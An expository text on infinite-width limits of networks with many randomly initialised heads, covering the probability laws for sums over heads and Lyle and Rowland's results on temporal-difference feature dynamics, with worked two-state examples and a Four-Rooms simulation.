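# Infinite-width limits of neural network training: what happens to many randomly initialised heads as their number grows

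## Heads, gradient flow and the laws for sums of random terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training starts the weights at random values and changes them step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to those its designers want. This process is hard to describe exactly because each weight influences how the others change. One way around the difficulty is to study very wide networks, in which many parts of the same kind work side by side. When the network adds up the contributions of these parts, the randomness of their starting values may average out or approach a bell curve, and either way the training equations become simpler. An infinite-width limit is the description obtained as the number of parts goes to infinity.

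Several such limits exist. In some, as Huang and Deng (2026) explain in their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, the network trains like a linear model and its internal features barely change. In others, the features keep evolving. Much of the difference comes from how the sum over parts is scaled, so we begin with the scaling of sums.

### Shared features and M heads

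The simplest model first turns each input into a vector of K numbers, called features. Each of M heads then outputs a weighted sum of these shared features, using its own K weights. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) uses this model, with many heads predicting future reward, to study reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards.

In symbols, take n inputs and let the matrix Φ, with n rows and K columns, hold the features of input i in row i. Let the column vector $w_m$ hold the weights of head m. The head's predictions for all n inputs are then $\Phi w_m$. If $y_m$ is the column of n target values for that head, the squared loss is

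$$L = \tfrac12 \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \Phi w_m - y_m \rVert^2 .$$

Gradient descent lowers a loss L by repeatedly moving the weights θ a small step against the gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where η is the step size. If k steps count as a time t = ηk, then as η shrinks towards zero the steps merge into a smooth path that solves $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$, which is called gradient flow. For a single weight w with loss ½(w − y)², each step of gradient descent multiplies the error w − y by 1 − η, while gradient flow shrinks it as $e^{-t}$. With η = 0.1, ten steps leave 35% of the error, and gradient flow leaves 37% at t = 1. Gradient flow leaves out the effects of large steps and random batches of data, but it gives a differential equation, which is usually easier to solve than a long recursion.

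For the model with shared features, gradient flow reads

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -\alpha \sum_{m=1}^{M} (\Phi w_m - y_m)\, w_m^\top, \qquad \frac{dw_m}{dt} = -\beta\, \Phi^\top (\Phi w_m - y_m).$$

The learning rates α and β let features and heads move at different speeds, and setting β = 0 freezes the heads. Lyle and Rowland write the same pair of equations with targets that depend on the network's own predictions, as is usual in reinforcement learning. They also treat every entry of Φ as free to move independently, which is an idealisation. In a real network, earlier layers compute the features, so a change that helps with one input also shifts the features of other inputs.

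Multiplying out the equation for the features shows where the heads enter:

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -\alpha\, \Phi W_M + \alpha \sum_{m=1}^{M} y_m w_m^\top, \qquad W_M = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m w_m^\top .$$

At any moment, the heads affect how the features change only through two sums, regardless of the number of heads. The first is the K by K head matrix $W_M$, which is quadratic in the head weights. The second is linear in the head weights and includes the targets. If all heads share one target y, the second sum is y times the transpose of $\sum_m w_m$. At the start of training, both are sums of independent random terms.

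"Wide" can also refer to a different architecture, with a single output and many hidden units feeding it:

$$f(x) = s_M \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m\, \sigma(v_m^\top x).$$

Here hidden unit m has input weights $v_m$ and an output weight $a_m$, σ is a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, z), and $s_M$ is a scale factor that depends on M. This network's prediction is a sum over its hidden units. In a network with many output heads, no single prediction involves a sum over heads, and the sum appears only in the training signal that reaches the features. The mathematics at the start of training is the same in both cases, so we use "head" for any one of M parts with its own independently initialised weights, including a hidden unit.

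### Two kinds of convergence and three laws

A random quantity $X_M$ can approach a limit X in a strong or a weak sense. It converges in probability if, for every tolerance ε > 0, the probability that $X_M$ and X differ by more than ε goes to zero as M grows. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) points out that the chance of a sizeable gap vanishes, but the gap itself need not. A particular network with unlucky starting weights may still lie far from the limit.

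Convergence in distribution is a weaker condition, which requires only that $P(X_M \le x)$ approach $P(X \le x)$ at every x where the latter is continuous. *A Unified Scientific Basis for Inference* (2012) describes it as a property of the distribution functions rather than of the random variables. Suppose $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are independent draws from N(0, 1), the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum of the first M draws, divided by √M, has exactly the distribution N(0, 1) for every M, so it converges in distribution, but its value never settles on a fixed number. When M goes from 1,000 to 2,000, the new draws account for half of the variance, and the correlation between the old value and the new one is only about 0.71. For a network, a limit of this kind predicts how results spread over many random initialisations, but not the result of any one run.

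Convergence in distribution to a constant is equivalent to convergence in probability to that constant. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (de Lima, 2025) includes this result and Slutsky's theorem. The theorem says that if X_n converges in distribution to X and Y_n converges in probability to a constant c, then X_n + Y_n converges in distribution to X + c, and X_n Y_n converges in distribution to cX. We need this theorem for the feature equation when its quadratic sum converges to a constant and its linear sum stays random.

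The law of large numbers gives the fixed values. If the terms $X_1, \dots, X_M$ are independent and have the same distribution with a finite mean μ, then their average $\bar X_M = (X_1 + \dots + X_M)/M$ converges in probability to μ as M grows. The law does not specify how large M has to be for the average to be close to μ.

The Gaussians come from the central limit theorem. If the independent, identically distributed terms also have a finite, nonzero variance σ², then $\sqrt{M}(\bar X_M - \mu)$ converges in distribution to N(0, σ²). De Lima warns against the common misreading that the average itself becomes Gaussian once the sample passes some threshold, often put at 30. The average converges to the constant μ, while its deviation from μ, multiplied by √M, becomes Gaussian in the limit. If the terms have a finite third absolute moment, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error in the Gaussian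 approximation to any probability $P(\sqrt{M}(\bar X_M - \mu) \le x)$ by a constant times 1/√M. The constant is larger for lopsided or heavy-tailed terms.

Chebyshev's inequality is not a limit theorem at all. It applies to a single random variable X with finite variance and states that, for any a > 0,

$$P(|X - \mathbb{E}X| \ge a) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{a^2}.$$

Chebyshev's inequality holds because the variance is the average of (X − EX)², and outcomes at least a away from the mean contribute at least a² times their probability to that average. The proof doesn't assume independence or a particular shape of distribution. If X is the average of M independent terms, each with variance σ², its variance is σ²/M, because variances of independent terms add and dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M². The inequality then bounds the probability of an error of a or more by σ²/(Ma²). This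 bound goes to zero as M grows, which proves the law of large numbers for terms with finite variance, and it also holds at each finite M.

### Dividing by M or by √M

The right scaling for a sum depends on whether its terms cancel. A sum of M terms is typically of size √M if their mean is zero, because they largely cancel, and close to Mμ if they have a nonzero mean μ. For M independent draws $z_m$ from N(0, 1), the two scalings act as follows.

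| Sum over M heads | Divided by M | Divided by √M |
|---|---|---|
| $\sum z_m$ (terms of mean 0) | tends to 0 in probability | has distribution N(0, 1) |
| $\sum z_m^2$ (terms of mean 1) | tends to 1 in probability | grows like √M |

Drawing each initial head entry from N(0, 1/M) applies both scalings at once. Each entry equals $z_m/\sqrt{M}$, where $z_m$ is standard normal, so a linear sum of entries has a factor of 1/√M and a sum of their squares has a factor of 1/M. As M grows, the head matrix concentrates around the identity matrix, while the sum of the heads remains a Gaussian vector whose typical size does not depend on M.

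Lyle and Rowland compare this choice with another, in which the head entries come from N(0, 1) and the learning rate for the features is 1/M. The head matrix, once multiplied by the learning rate, has the same limit as before. But the linear sum is now also multiplied by 1/M, so it vanishes. When all heads share one target, the features therefore receive a random push towards it under the first choice and none under the second, although the two choices look interchangeable.

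For hidden units, the factor $s_M$ sets the scaling. If the output weights $a_m$ have mean zero and are independent of the input weights, then for large $M$ the untrained network's output at a given input is approximately Gaussian with $s_M = 1/\sqrt{M}$ and close to zero with $s_M = 1/M$. The scaling affects training more than this initial difference suggests, because $1/\sqrt{M}$ leads to the kernel limit and $1/M$ to the mean-field limit.

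### How many heads are enough

A diagonal entry of the head matrix makes a good test case. Fix one feature j and let $w_{mj}$ be the weight that head m gives it, drawn from N(0, 1/M). The entry is

$$S_M = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{mj}^2 .$$

Each square has mean 1/M, so $S_M$ has mean 1. The fourth moment of a Gaussian with variance s² is 3s⁴, so its square has variance 3s⁴ − s⁴ = 2s⁴. With s² = 1/M this is 2/M² per head, and M independent heads together give a variance of 2/M. (Lyle and Rowland use 1/M for this variance in their proof. The slip does not affect their limit, but it would halve the head counts below.)

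By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that $S_M$ differs from 1 by more than 0.1 is at most (2/M)/0.01 = 200/M. This bound is 5% at M = 4,000, so 4,000 heads are enough for $S_M$ to lie within 0.1 of 1 with probability at least 95%.

The central limit theorem suggests a much smaller number. If we treat $S_M$ as Gaussian with standard deviation √(2/M), it stays within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, and setting 1.96·√(2/M) equal to 0.1 gives M ≈ 770. We can check this exactly in this example, because M times $S_M$ follows a chi-squared distribution with M degrees of freedom, which also gives a probability of 95.0% at M = 770. At the 4,000 heads from Chebyshev's inequality, the true probability of an error above 0.1 is roughly one in 100,000, compared with the 5% that the inequality guarantees as an upper bound.

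The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every distribution with the given variance, including the least favourable one. That distribution puts a little probability at exactly a above the mean, the same amount at a below it, and the rest on the mean. All of its variance comes from deviations of size a, so the inequality becomes an equality. By contrast, most of a Gaussian's variance comes from small deviations, and very little comes from its tails.

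The gap widens as the required confidence rises. De Lima compares the sample sizes needed for a failure probability δ, which are proportional to 1/δ under Chebyshev's inequality and to ln(1/δ) under the Gaussian approximation. In the example, moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the Chebyshev sample size from 4,000 to 200,000, but the Gaussian one only from about 770 to about 2,170.

The larger figure, from Chebyshev's inequality, is still useful. The figure of 770 relies on an approximation that the central limit theorem justifies only for large M, and the theorem alone does not establish whether 770 is large enough. Chebyshev's inequality holds at every M and requires only the variance, which is often all a researcher can calculate for a complicated sum. A loose bound that goes to zero also proves that a limit exists just as well as a tight one.

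Bounding the error of the whole matrix takes more heads than bounding that of a single entry. The off-diagonal entries of $W_M$ have mean 0 and variance 1/M, and summing the Chebyshev bounds over all the distinct entries gives K(K + 3)/(2Mε²) as a bound on the probability that any of them differs from its limit by ε or more. With K = 10 features, guaranteeing that every entry is within 0.1 of its limit with 95% probability requires 130,000 heads. That number is as pessimistic as the 4,000 for a single entry, but the dependence on K reflects a real restriction, because the argument holds K fixed while M grows and fails if the number of features grows as fast as the number of heads.

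### What training does to independence

The calculations above describe the heads before training begins. During training, $dw_m/dt$ depends on Φ, which changes in a way that depends on all the heads. The weights of two heads are therefore no longer independent after any positive amount of training time, and the calculations don't apply to them directly.

The effect of the resulting dependence varies with its strength. Take M terms with variance 1 and a covariance c between each pair. Their average has variance 1/M + c(M − 1)/M, which for fixed c tends to c rather than zero as M grows. With c = 0.01, an average over 4,000 heads fluctuates about as much as an average over 100 independent ones. If c shrinks like 1/M, the law of large numbers still holds. Under 1/√M scaling, though, the variance of the sum is 1 + (M − 1)c, so a covariance of order 1/M changes the variance even as M → ∞ and can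 therefore alter a Gaussian limit.

Freezing the heads avoids the problem because $W_M$ keeps its initial value throughout training. The proof then only has to show that the solutions of a differential equation converge when its coefficients do. Lyle and Rowland prove their limits for frozen heads, but in their experiments, trained heads moved the features differently from what those limits predict. A limit for trained heads needs a further argument, either that each head moves too little to matter or that the heads stay nearly independent as they move.

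## Frozen heads that share one set of features

If the heads keep their starting values, both sums over heads in the feature equation stay constant during training, so the equation becomes linear in Φ. Lyle and Rowland use this to find the many-head limit for value prediction, where each head's target depends on the network's own predictions. Their Theorem 4.1 combines the limits of two random sums with the solution of a linear differential equation.

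### Value prediction by temporal differences

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent moves between states, such as the squares of a board, and collects rewards. Suppose there are n states and the agent acts by a fixed rule. The entry in row x and column y of the matrix P is the probability of moving from state x to state y, and the vector R lists the average reward in each state. The value of a state is the expected sum of all future rewards, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

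A state's value equals its own reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. For all states together this gives V = R + γPV, and therefore $V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R$.

An agent rarely knows P and R, so it has to estimate V from experience. In temporal-difference learning, it adjusts its prediction toward a target after every step. The target for the current state is the reward just received plus γ times the agent's prediction for the next state. If the agent predicts 5 for the current state, receives a reward of 1 and predicts 6 for the next state, then with γ = 0.9 the target is 6.4, so the prediction for the current state increases.

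The target contains a prediction, so it also depends on the weights, but the gradient step treats it as a constant. Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, describe this as a semi-gradient update, meaning gradient descent on the squared error without the derivative through the target. With the full derivative, $(I - \gamma P)^\top (I - \gamma P)$ would replace $I - \gamma P$ below, and the features would decay at different rates.

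Now let M heads read the same features and all predict the same value function. They differ only in their random starting weights. Averaged over the possible next states, the target of head m is $y_m = R + \gamma P \Phi w_m$. Putting this into the feature equation gives

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -\alpha\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi\, W_M + \alpha\, R\, s_M^\top, \qquad s_M = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m .$$

The first term pulls the features towards zero at rates that depend on the environment, and the second pushes every feature column in the direction of the reward vector. This version weights all states equally. Tang and Munos weight each state by how often the agent visits it, which multiplies the right-hand side by a diagonal matrix of visit frequencies. They also point out that freezing the heads greatly simplifies the problem, since features and heads that learn together form a coupled, nonlinear system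 for which no general guarantee exists. Lyle and Rowland justify the simplification by noting that some practical systems train features and value weights separately.

### The limits of the two sums

Theorem 4.1 covers the two scalings that Lyle and Rowland compare. We call them small heads (entries drawn from N(0, 1/M), with α = 1) and a small learning rate (entries drawn from N(0, 1), with α = 1/M).

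For small heads, with K fixed, Lemma A.4 shows that $W_M$ converges in probability to the identity matrix $I$. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to each entry of $W_M$.

The linear sum $s_M$ is exactly N(0, I) at every M, so we don't need a limit theorem for it. We would need the central limit theorem for other starting distributions, such as weights that equal +1/√M or −1/√M with equal probability.

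The two sums come from the same heads and therefore depend on each other. Slutsky's theorem still applies, because it requires only that one of them converge to a constant. The pair $(W_M, s_M)$ converges in distribution to (I, ε), where ε is a Gaussian vector with distribution N(0, I), and the limiting equation is

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi + R\,\varepsilon^\top .$$

The vector ε is random across initialisations but constant during training, so two networks with very many heads and the same starting features will follow different paths if the agent receives rewards.

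With a small learning rate, the quadratic sum has the same limit but the linear sum vanishes. The reward therefore drops out, and the limit is dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ. (The printed proof loses the minus sign in several lines, but the theorem has it.)

A change of units explains the difference. Multiplying the features by √M and dividing the heads by √M leaves every prediction Φw the same, and turns the equation for a small learning rate into the one for small heads, except that training begins from features √M times as large. The reward then contributes the same amount in both equations, but with a small learning rate the size of the starting features relative to that contribution grows without bound as M increases.

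### From the derivative to the trajectory

The features on the right-hand side themselves depend on M, so a limit for the derivative does not by itself give a limit for the path. For frozen heads an exact solution closes the gap. The head matrix is symmetric and has K perpendicular eigenvectors $q_k$ of length 1, vectors that it only stretches, by factors $\mu_k \ge 0$. The product $\Phi q_k$ is a weighted mix of the K features. With small heads, multiplying the feature equation by $q_k$ gives

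$$\frac{d(\Phi q_k)}{dt} = -\mu_k\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi q_k + (s_M^\top q_k)\, R .$$

Each mix evolves independently of the others. Without reward, its solution is $\exp(-\mu_k t (I - \gamma P))\,\Phi_0 q_k$, where the matrix exponential is the usual power series for the exponential with a matrix in place of the number. This is the solution of the limiting equation, except that time runs $\mu_k$ times as fast. A network with finitely many heads thus behaves like K copies of the limit running at slightly different speeds $\mu_k$, which all tend to 1 as M grows.

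The exponential is a continuous function of its matrix, so the features converge at each fixed time. For the case without reward, Lyle and Rowland strengthen this to uniform convergence on any finite interval [0, T], so the largest gap between the features and their limit over the interval goes to zero. They argue that the speed of the trajectories is bounded, so trajectories that are close on a fine grid of times are also close in between. The same bound must hold for all M, which the proof does not spell out. It does hold with probability approaching 1, because $W_M$ stays close to the identity.

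Rewards require no new idea. The whole path on [0, T] is a continuous function of $W_M$ and $s_M$, so it converges in distribution along with them. The limiting path for small heads is

$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I - \gamma P)}\,(\Phi_0 - V\varepsilon^\top) + V\varepsilon^\top,$$

and the path for a small learning rate is the same formula with ε = 0.

### Alignment with the eigenvectors of the transition matrix

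The limit without reward depends on the environment only through P. Suppose that P has n real, distinct eigenvalues $1 = \lambda_1 > \lambda_2 > \dots > \lambda_n$ with eigenvectors $U_1, \dots, U_n$. The part of a feature that lies along $U_i$ then decays as $e^{-(1 - \gamma\lambda_i)t}$. The parts with the largest eigenvalues decay most slowly, so they dominate late in training.

Each column of Φ eventually points almost along $U_1$, the constant function. The K columns together retain more, because combining them so that the $U_1$ parts cancel reveals the next-slowest eigenvectors. Lyle and Rowland prove in Corollary 4.2 that, for almost every starting point, the K-dimensional space spanned by the columns approaches the span of $U_1, \dots, U_K$, as measured by the angles between the two spaces.

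These leading eigenvectors are useful features in many environments because they vary smoothly. Replacing each state's value with the average over its possible next states hardly changes an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is near 1. The same averaging nearly flips the sign of an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is near −1, so its values differ sharply between states one step apart.

The 2021 paper ranks the eigenvalues by absolute value, but the decay rate 1 − γλ depends on their signed value. If two eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.95 and γ is 0.9, the decay rates are 0.55 and 1.855, so the eigenvector for 0.5 survives even though −0.95 has the larger absolute value. The doctoral thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) restates the theorem and assumes the ordering by signed value.

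Assuming real, distinct eigenvalues also restricts the environment. With repeated eigenvalues, Lyle and Rowland still obtain convergence to the space spanned by the tied eigenvectors. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, so the top K directions may not span a real space that P maps into itself, as *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes.

Although the features align in direction, they shrink to zero without reward. All eigenvalues of P are at most 1, so every decay rate is positive, and the slowest part decays as $e^{-(1-\gamma)t}$. Lyle and Rowland warn that if an agent goes a long time without reward, its features may collapse before there is anything to predict. One remedy they study is to give each head its own random reward.

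A shared reward prevents the shrinkage when the heads are small, but the features then collapse in another way. They converge to $V\varepsilon^\top$, in which every column is a multiple of the value function, so all K features carry the same information. The eigenvectors still determine how Φ approaches this limit, because the difference between Φ and the limit obeys the equation without reward.

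If the M heads are divided evenly into L groups with discount factors $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_L$, each group's part of $W_M$ tends to I/L, and the limiting equation contains only the average of the discount factors. Two groups with discount factors 0.9 and 0.99 therefore shape the features exactly as one group with 0.945 would. If the groups predict the values of different policies (rules for choosing actions), their transition matrices are averaged in the same way. Lyle and Rowland find it counterintuitive that extra tasks add nothing, and suggest initialising each group's heads in a separate subspace so that the groups shape different features.

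### An example with two states

In an example with two states, the agent stays where it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The matrix P has eigenvalue 1 with eigenvector (1, 1) and eigenvalue 0.8 with eigenvector (1, −1). For γ = 0.9 the decay rates are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

Let there be a single feature that starts at 1 in state one and 0 in state two, which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Without reward, the limit at t = 10 is

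$$\tfrac12 e^{-1}\,(1, 1) + \tfrac12 e^{-2.8}\,(1, -1) \approx (0.214,\ 0.154).$$

The angle between the feature and the constant vector (1, 1) started at 45° and is now about 9°. At t = 30 it is about 0.3° and both entries have shrunk to 0.025, so the feature is almost useless for telling the two states apart.

With one feature, the head matrix is a single random number with mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/M), which is 0.1 for M = 200. This number multiplies the speed of training. For M = 200, the feature at t = 10 is (0.244, 0.163) if the number is one standard deviation below its mean, and (0.189, 0.143) if it is one above. The first entry typically lies within about 14% of its limit.

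The relative error increases with training time. At t = 30, a decay rate that is 10% too low leaves the slower component 35% above its limit. The relative error of a component with decay rate b is roughly bt√(2/M), so the number of heads M must grow in proportion to t² to keep it constant. The absolute error stays small because the component itself shrinks. To first order, the typical absolute error never exceeds √(2/M)/e of the component's starting size, or about 4% for M = 200.

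Adding a reward changes this. If state one gives a reward of 1 and state two gives none, then V ≈ (6.79, 3.21). With small heads, the limit at t = 10 is about (0.21 + 4.84ε, 0.15 + 1.48ε), where ε is drawn from N(0, 1), so the random term outweighs what remains of the starting feature.

With a small learning rate, the reward term is smaller by a factor of √M and vanishes in the limit. At M = 200, its standard deviation in state one is still about 0.34, compared with the 0.21 that the limit predicts. It takes roughly 51,000 heads to reduce this to a tenth of the predicted value. The reward term shrinks slowly, as 1/√M, while the term that the limit keeps shrinks exponentially in time.

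### Where training ends

If M is at least K, the head matrix has an inverse with probability 1. Setting the derivative to zero then gives the endpoint for small heads,

$$\Phi_\infty = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R\, s_M^\top W_M^{-1} = V c_M^\top, \qquad c_M = W_M^{-1} s_M .$$

As $M$ grows, $c_M$ converges in distribution to $\varepsilon$, so the endpoint of the finite system converges to the endpoint $V\varepsilon^\top$ of the limiting system. The result is the same whether $t$ or $M$ is sent to infinity first.

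With a small learning rate, the endpoint is $V c_M^\top/\sqrt{M}$, which tends to zero as M grows. The values therefore agree again in both orders of the limits, but the directions do not. In the two-state example, the single feature ends up parallel to V at any finite M, at an angle of about 20° to the constant vector. If M goes to infinity first, the reward term vanishes and the angle tends to zero. At finite M, alignment with the eigenvectors therefore occurs at intermediate times, after the faster components have died out and before the reward term takes over.

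The vector $c_M$ also determines how well the heads predict. At the endpoint, head m predicts V multiplied by $w_m^\top c_M$, so a perfect prediction requires $w_m^\top c_M = 1$. The vector $c_M$ is the least-squares solution of the M equations $w_m^\top c = 1$ in K unknowns. For M ≤ K, the equations have a joint solution and every head learns the correct values. For M > K, they cannot all hold, and on average over the random heads, the features remove only a fraction K/M of the squared error that a prediction of zero would make.

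When there are many frozen heads, the features therefore evolve in a simple way, but the value predictions are poor. With 10 features and 200 heads, training removes about 5% of the squared error. Using these features requires training a new head on them or letting the existing heads learn.

### How many heads count as many

The expected squared distance between $W_M$ and I, summed over all entries, is K(K + 1)/M, because the K diagonal entries each have variance 2/M and the K(K − 1) others each have variance 1/M. The identity matrix has squared size K, so the relative error is about √((K + 1)/M). The number of heads M must therefore be large compared with the number of features K for $W_M$ to be close to I.

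Since the eigenvalues of $W_M$ are the clock speeds, their spread describes the error more directly. For large K and M they fill a range from about (1 − √(K/M))² to (1 + √(K/M))². These ends come from squaring the corresponding limits for the singular values of a rectangular random matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors. According to *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010), Silverstein proved the lower end for Gaussian matrices, and Bai and Yin treated both ends for general distributions. These results are asymptotic, and *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) develops counterparts that hold at every size. At K = 10 the ends are somewhat less sharp, but the range is a good guide.

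| K = 10 features | M = 20 | M = 200 | M = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error of the head matrix | 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Approximate range of clock speeds | 0.09 to 2.9 | 0.60 to 1.50 | 0.86 to 1.15 |
| Mean squared size of the final features, relative to the limit | 2.2 | 1.06 | 1.006 |
| Share of squared prediction error that training removes | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

The third row, for small heads with a reward, equals M/(M − K − 1). It exceeds 1 because a low clock speed in $W_M$ becomes a large factor in $W_M^{-1}$. At M = K + 1 the mean is infinite.

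If there are fewer heads than features (M < K), K − M independent combinations of features keep their starting values throughout training. These combinations are perpendicular to all M heads, so their speed is zero, and the reward doesn't push them because $s_M$ is itself a sum of heads. For example, a single head on ten features trains one direction and leaves the other nine unchanged.

Alignment with the leading eigenvectors requires far fewer heads than it takes for the speeds to approach their limits. Without reward, alignment occurs for every M ≥ K if training lasts long enough. The span of the columns is a mixture of all possible sets of K eigenvectors. Each set's contribution decays at a rate that is the sum of K terms, each a clock speed times a decay rate 1 − γλ. As long as all clock speeds are positive, the K slowest eigenvectors give the smallest sum, so their contribution eventually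 dominates. Unequal clock speeds change how long alignment takes, and the slowest clock can delay it considerably.

### The Four-Rooms simulation

Lyle and Rowland compared the theory with a simulated grid of 105 cells, divided into four rooms, in which the agent moves at random and never receives a reward. They used 10 features per cell and solved the feature equation numerically up to t = 100. They ran it with 1, 20 or 200 heads, frozen or trained, and drew the starting features from either a Gaussian or a small random neural network.

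With one frozen head, the features stayed largely where they began, consistent with the nine directions that do not move. With 20 and 200 frozen heads, they converged to smooth eigenvectors of the transition matrix. In some runs the features collapsed to zero, as the theory predicts, so early that the plots stop before t = 100.

The result for 20 heads is further from the limit than it looks. The table's estimate is that by t = 100 the slowest mix of features has run for only about 9 units of the limiting time, and the fastest for about 290. The smooth features at M = 20 are therefore evidence for the alignment, which requires only M ≥ K, but they are little evidence that the limiting trajectory is accurate. The evidence is also mostly visual, since Lyle and Rowland plot individual features and their overlap with the eigenvectors but do not report how the distance from the predicted path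 falls as M grows.

With 20 trained heads, a feature first came to resemble a smooth eigenvector, as it did with frozen heads, but later converged to the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, whose values jump between neighbouring cells. In the frozen-head limit, this component should disappear first. Lyle and Rowland do not explain the reversal. When heads and features learn together at similar speeds, their theorem therefore describes at most the early part of training.

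Lyle's thesis adds that analogous results hold for trained heads if their learning rate shrinks appropriately as M grows, though it gives no proof for this model. Results without such a restriction need other tools and assumptions. For example, *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for two-layer networks of finite width that update features and heads together, but only in a family of environments constructed for the purpose.

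## Heads that each predict a random target

Without reward, frozen heads let the shared features shrink to zero, and a single shared reward turns every feature into a multiple of one value function. Lyle and Rowland avoid both outcomes by giving each head its own random reward function. Researchers call these artificial rewards cumulants. The agent predicts the discounted sum of future cumulants but never tries to collect them, and the prediction errors train the features.

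### A limit for a sum of products

Let the column $r_m$ list the cumulant of head m in each of the n states. These columns are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and they are independent of the head weights. With frozen small heads (entries from N(0, 1/M), α = 1), the feature equation becomes

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi\, W_M + G_M, \qquad G_M = \sum_{m=1}^{M} r_m w_m^\top .$$

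The head matrix still tends to the identity, so only $G_M$ is new. Writing each weight as $w_{mk} = z_{mk}/\sqrt{M}$, with $z_{mk}$ standard normal, gives its entry for state x and feature k:

$$G_M(x,k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} \sum_{m=1}^{M} r_m(x)\, z_{mk} .$$

The M products are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and variance $\Sigma_{xx}$. By the central limit theorem, the entry converges in distribution to N(0, $\Sigma_{xx}$). The theorem is needed here because the product of two Gaussians is not Gaussian, whereas with a shared reward the linear sum was a sum of Gaussian weights and so exactly Gaussian at every M. The product's distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. For standard normal factors, its fourth moment is 9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The fourth moment of the scaled sum is 3 + 6/M, so its tails are close to Gaussian within a few dozen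 heads.

The vector version of the theorem applies to all entries jointly. The covariance between the entries (x, j) and (y, k) is $\Sigma_{xy}$ if j = k and zero otherwise. The limit is therefore a random matrix $Z_\Sigma$ with K independent columns, each distributed as N(0, Σ).

If we hold the cumulants fixed and let only the weights vary, the columns of $G_M$ are exactly Gaussian at every M, with covariance $\frac1M \sum_m r_m r_m^\top$. By the law of large numbers, this sampled covariance converges to Σ, which gives a second proof of the limit. At finite M, the error comes from the difference between the sampled covariance and Σ. All K columns share this sampled covariance and lie in the span of the M cumulants, so with fewer heads than states, $G_M$ has no component along some directions in state space.

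Slutsky's theorem combines the limits of $W_M$ and $G_M$, and the solution of the resulting linear equation is Theorem 4.3 of Lyle and Rowland:

$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I - \gamma P)}\,(\Phi_0 - \Psi Z_\Sigma) + \Psi Z_\Sigma, \qquad \Psi = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}.$$

As t grows, the features converge to $\Psi Z_\Sigma$, whose columns are each Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Psi \Sigma \Psi^\top$. Because the columns are independent, they span K dimensions with probability 1 if Σ has rank K or more, so the features neither vanish nor become copies of one another.

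This depends on the scaling. With a small learning rate (entries from N(0, 1), α = 1/M), the sum of products shrinks like 1/√M and the collapse returns. Even with small heads, an extra head that predicts the real reward adds a term of size only 1/√M, so the real task does not influence the features in the limit. Lyle and Rowland list the same endpoint with and without a real reward.

### The two-state example

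In the two-state environment, let the cumulants be independent standard normal numbers, so that Σ = I. The matrix Ψ has the same eigenvectors as P, with eigenvalues 1/0.1 = 10 for (1, 1) and 1/0.28 ≈ 3.57 for (1, −1). The endpoint of a feature therefore has variance 100 along (1, 1) and about 12.8 along (1, −1). The cumulants have equal variance in both directions, but a reward that is the same in both states accumulates over time, while one with opposite signs partly cancels as the agent switches between states.

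The preference for smooth features develops gradually. Starting from zero, the standard deviations along the two eigenvectors grow to 0.95 and 0.87 at t = 1, 6.3 and 3.4 at t = 10, and finally 10 and 3.57. Even at the end, the feature is likely but not certain to be near the constant vector, and the median angle between them is about 20°.

In larger environments with Σ = I, the directions of greatest variance are the left singular vectors of Ψ, which Lyle and Rowland call resolvent singular basis functions. They coincide with the eigenvectors of P if P is symmetric but can differ from them otherwise. Among all sets of K features, the K leading singular vectors minimise the expected squared error of the best linear fit to the value function when the unknown reward is drawn from N(0, I). Random cumulants produce a random draw of features that is weighted towards these vectors but does not match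 them exactly. During training, $\Phi_t - \Phi_\infty$ still aligns with the K slowest-decaying eigenvectors of P.

Lyle and Rowland compared both kinds of features on a chain of 30 states, using a sequence of improving policies and four features at a time. Features computed from Ψ for one policy generally fitted the value functions of other policies better than eigenvectors or random features did. But when they added the current value function to each set, the eigenvectors gave the better fit to the next policy's value function.

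### Why several tasks act like one

Heads can also have different real tasks. As the previous section showed, L equal groups of frozen heads with discount factors $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_L$ act in the limit like one group with the average discount factor. In the two-state example with a reward of 1 in state one, the value function is about (6.8, 3.2) for a discount factor of 0.9 and (52.4, 47.6) for 0.99. If half the heads predict the first and half predict the second, the features end up as multiples of (11.1, 7.0), which is the value function for 0.945 and is not the target of any head.

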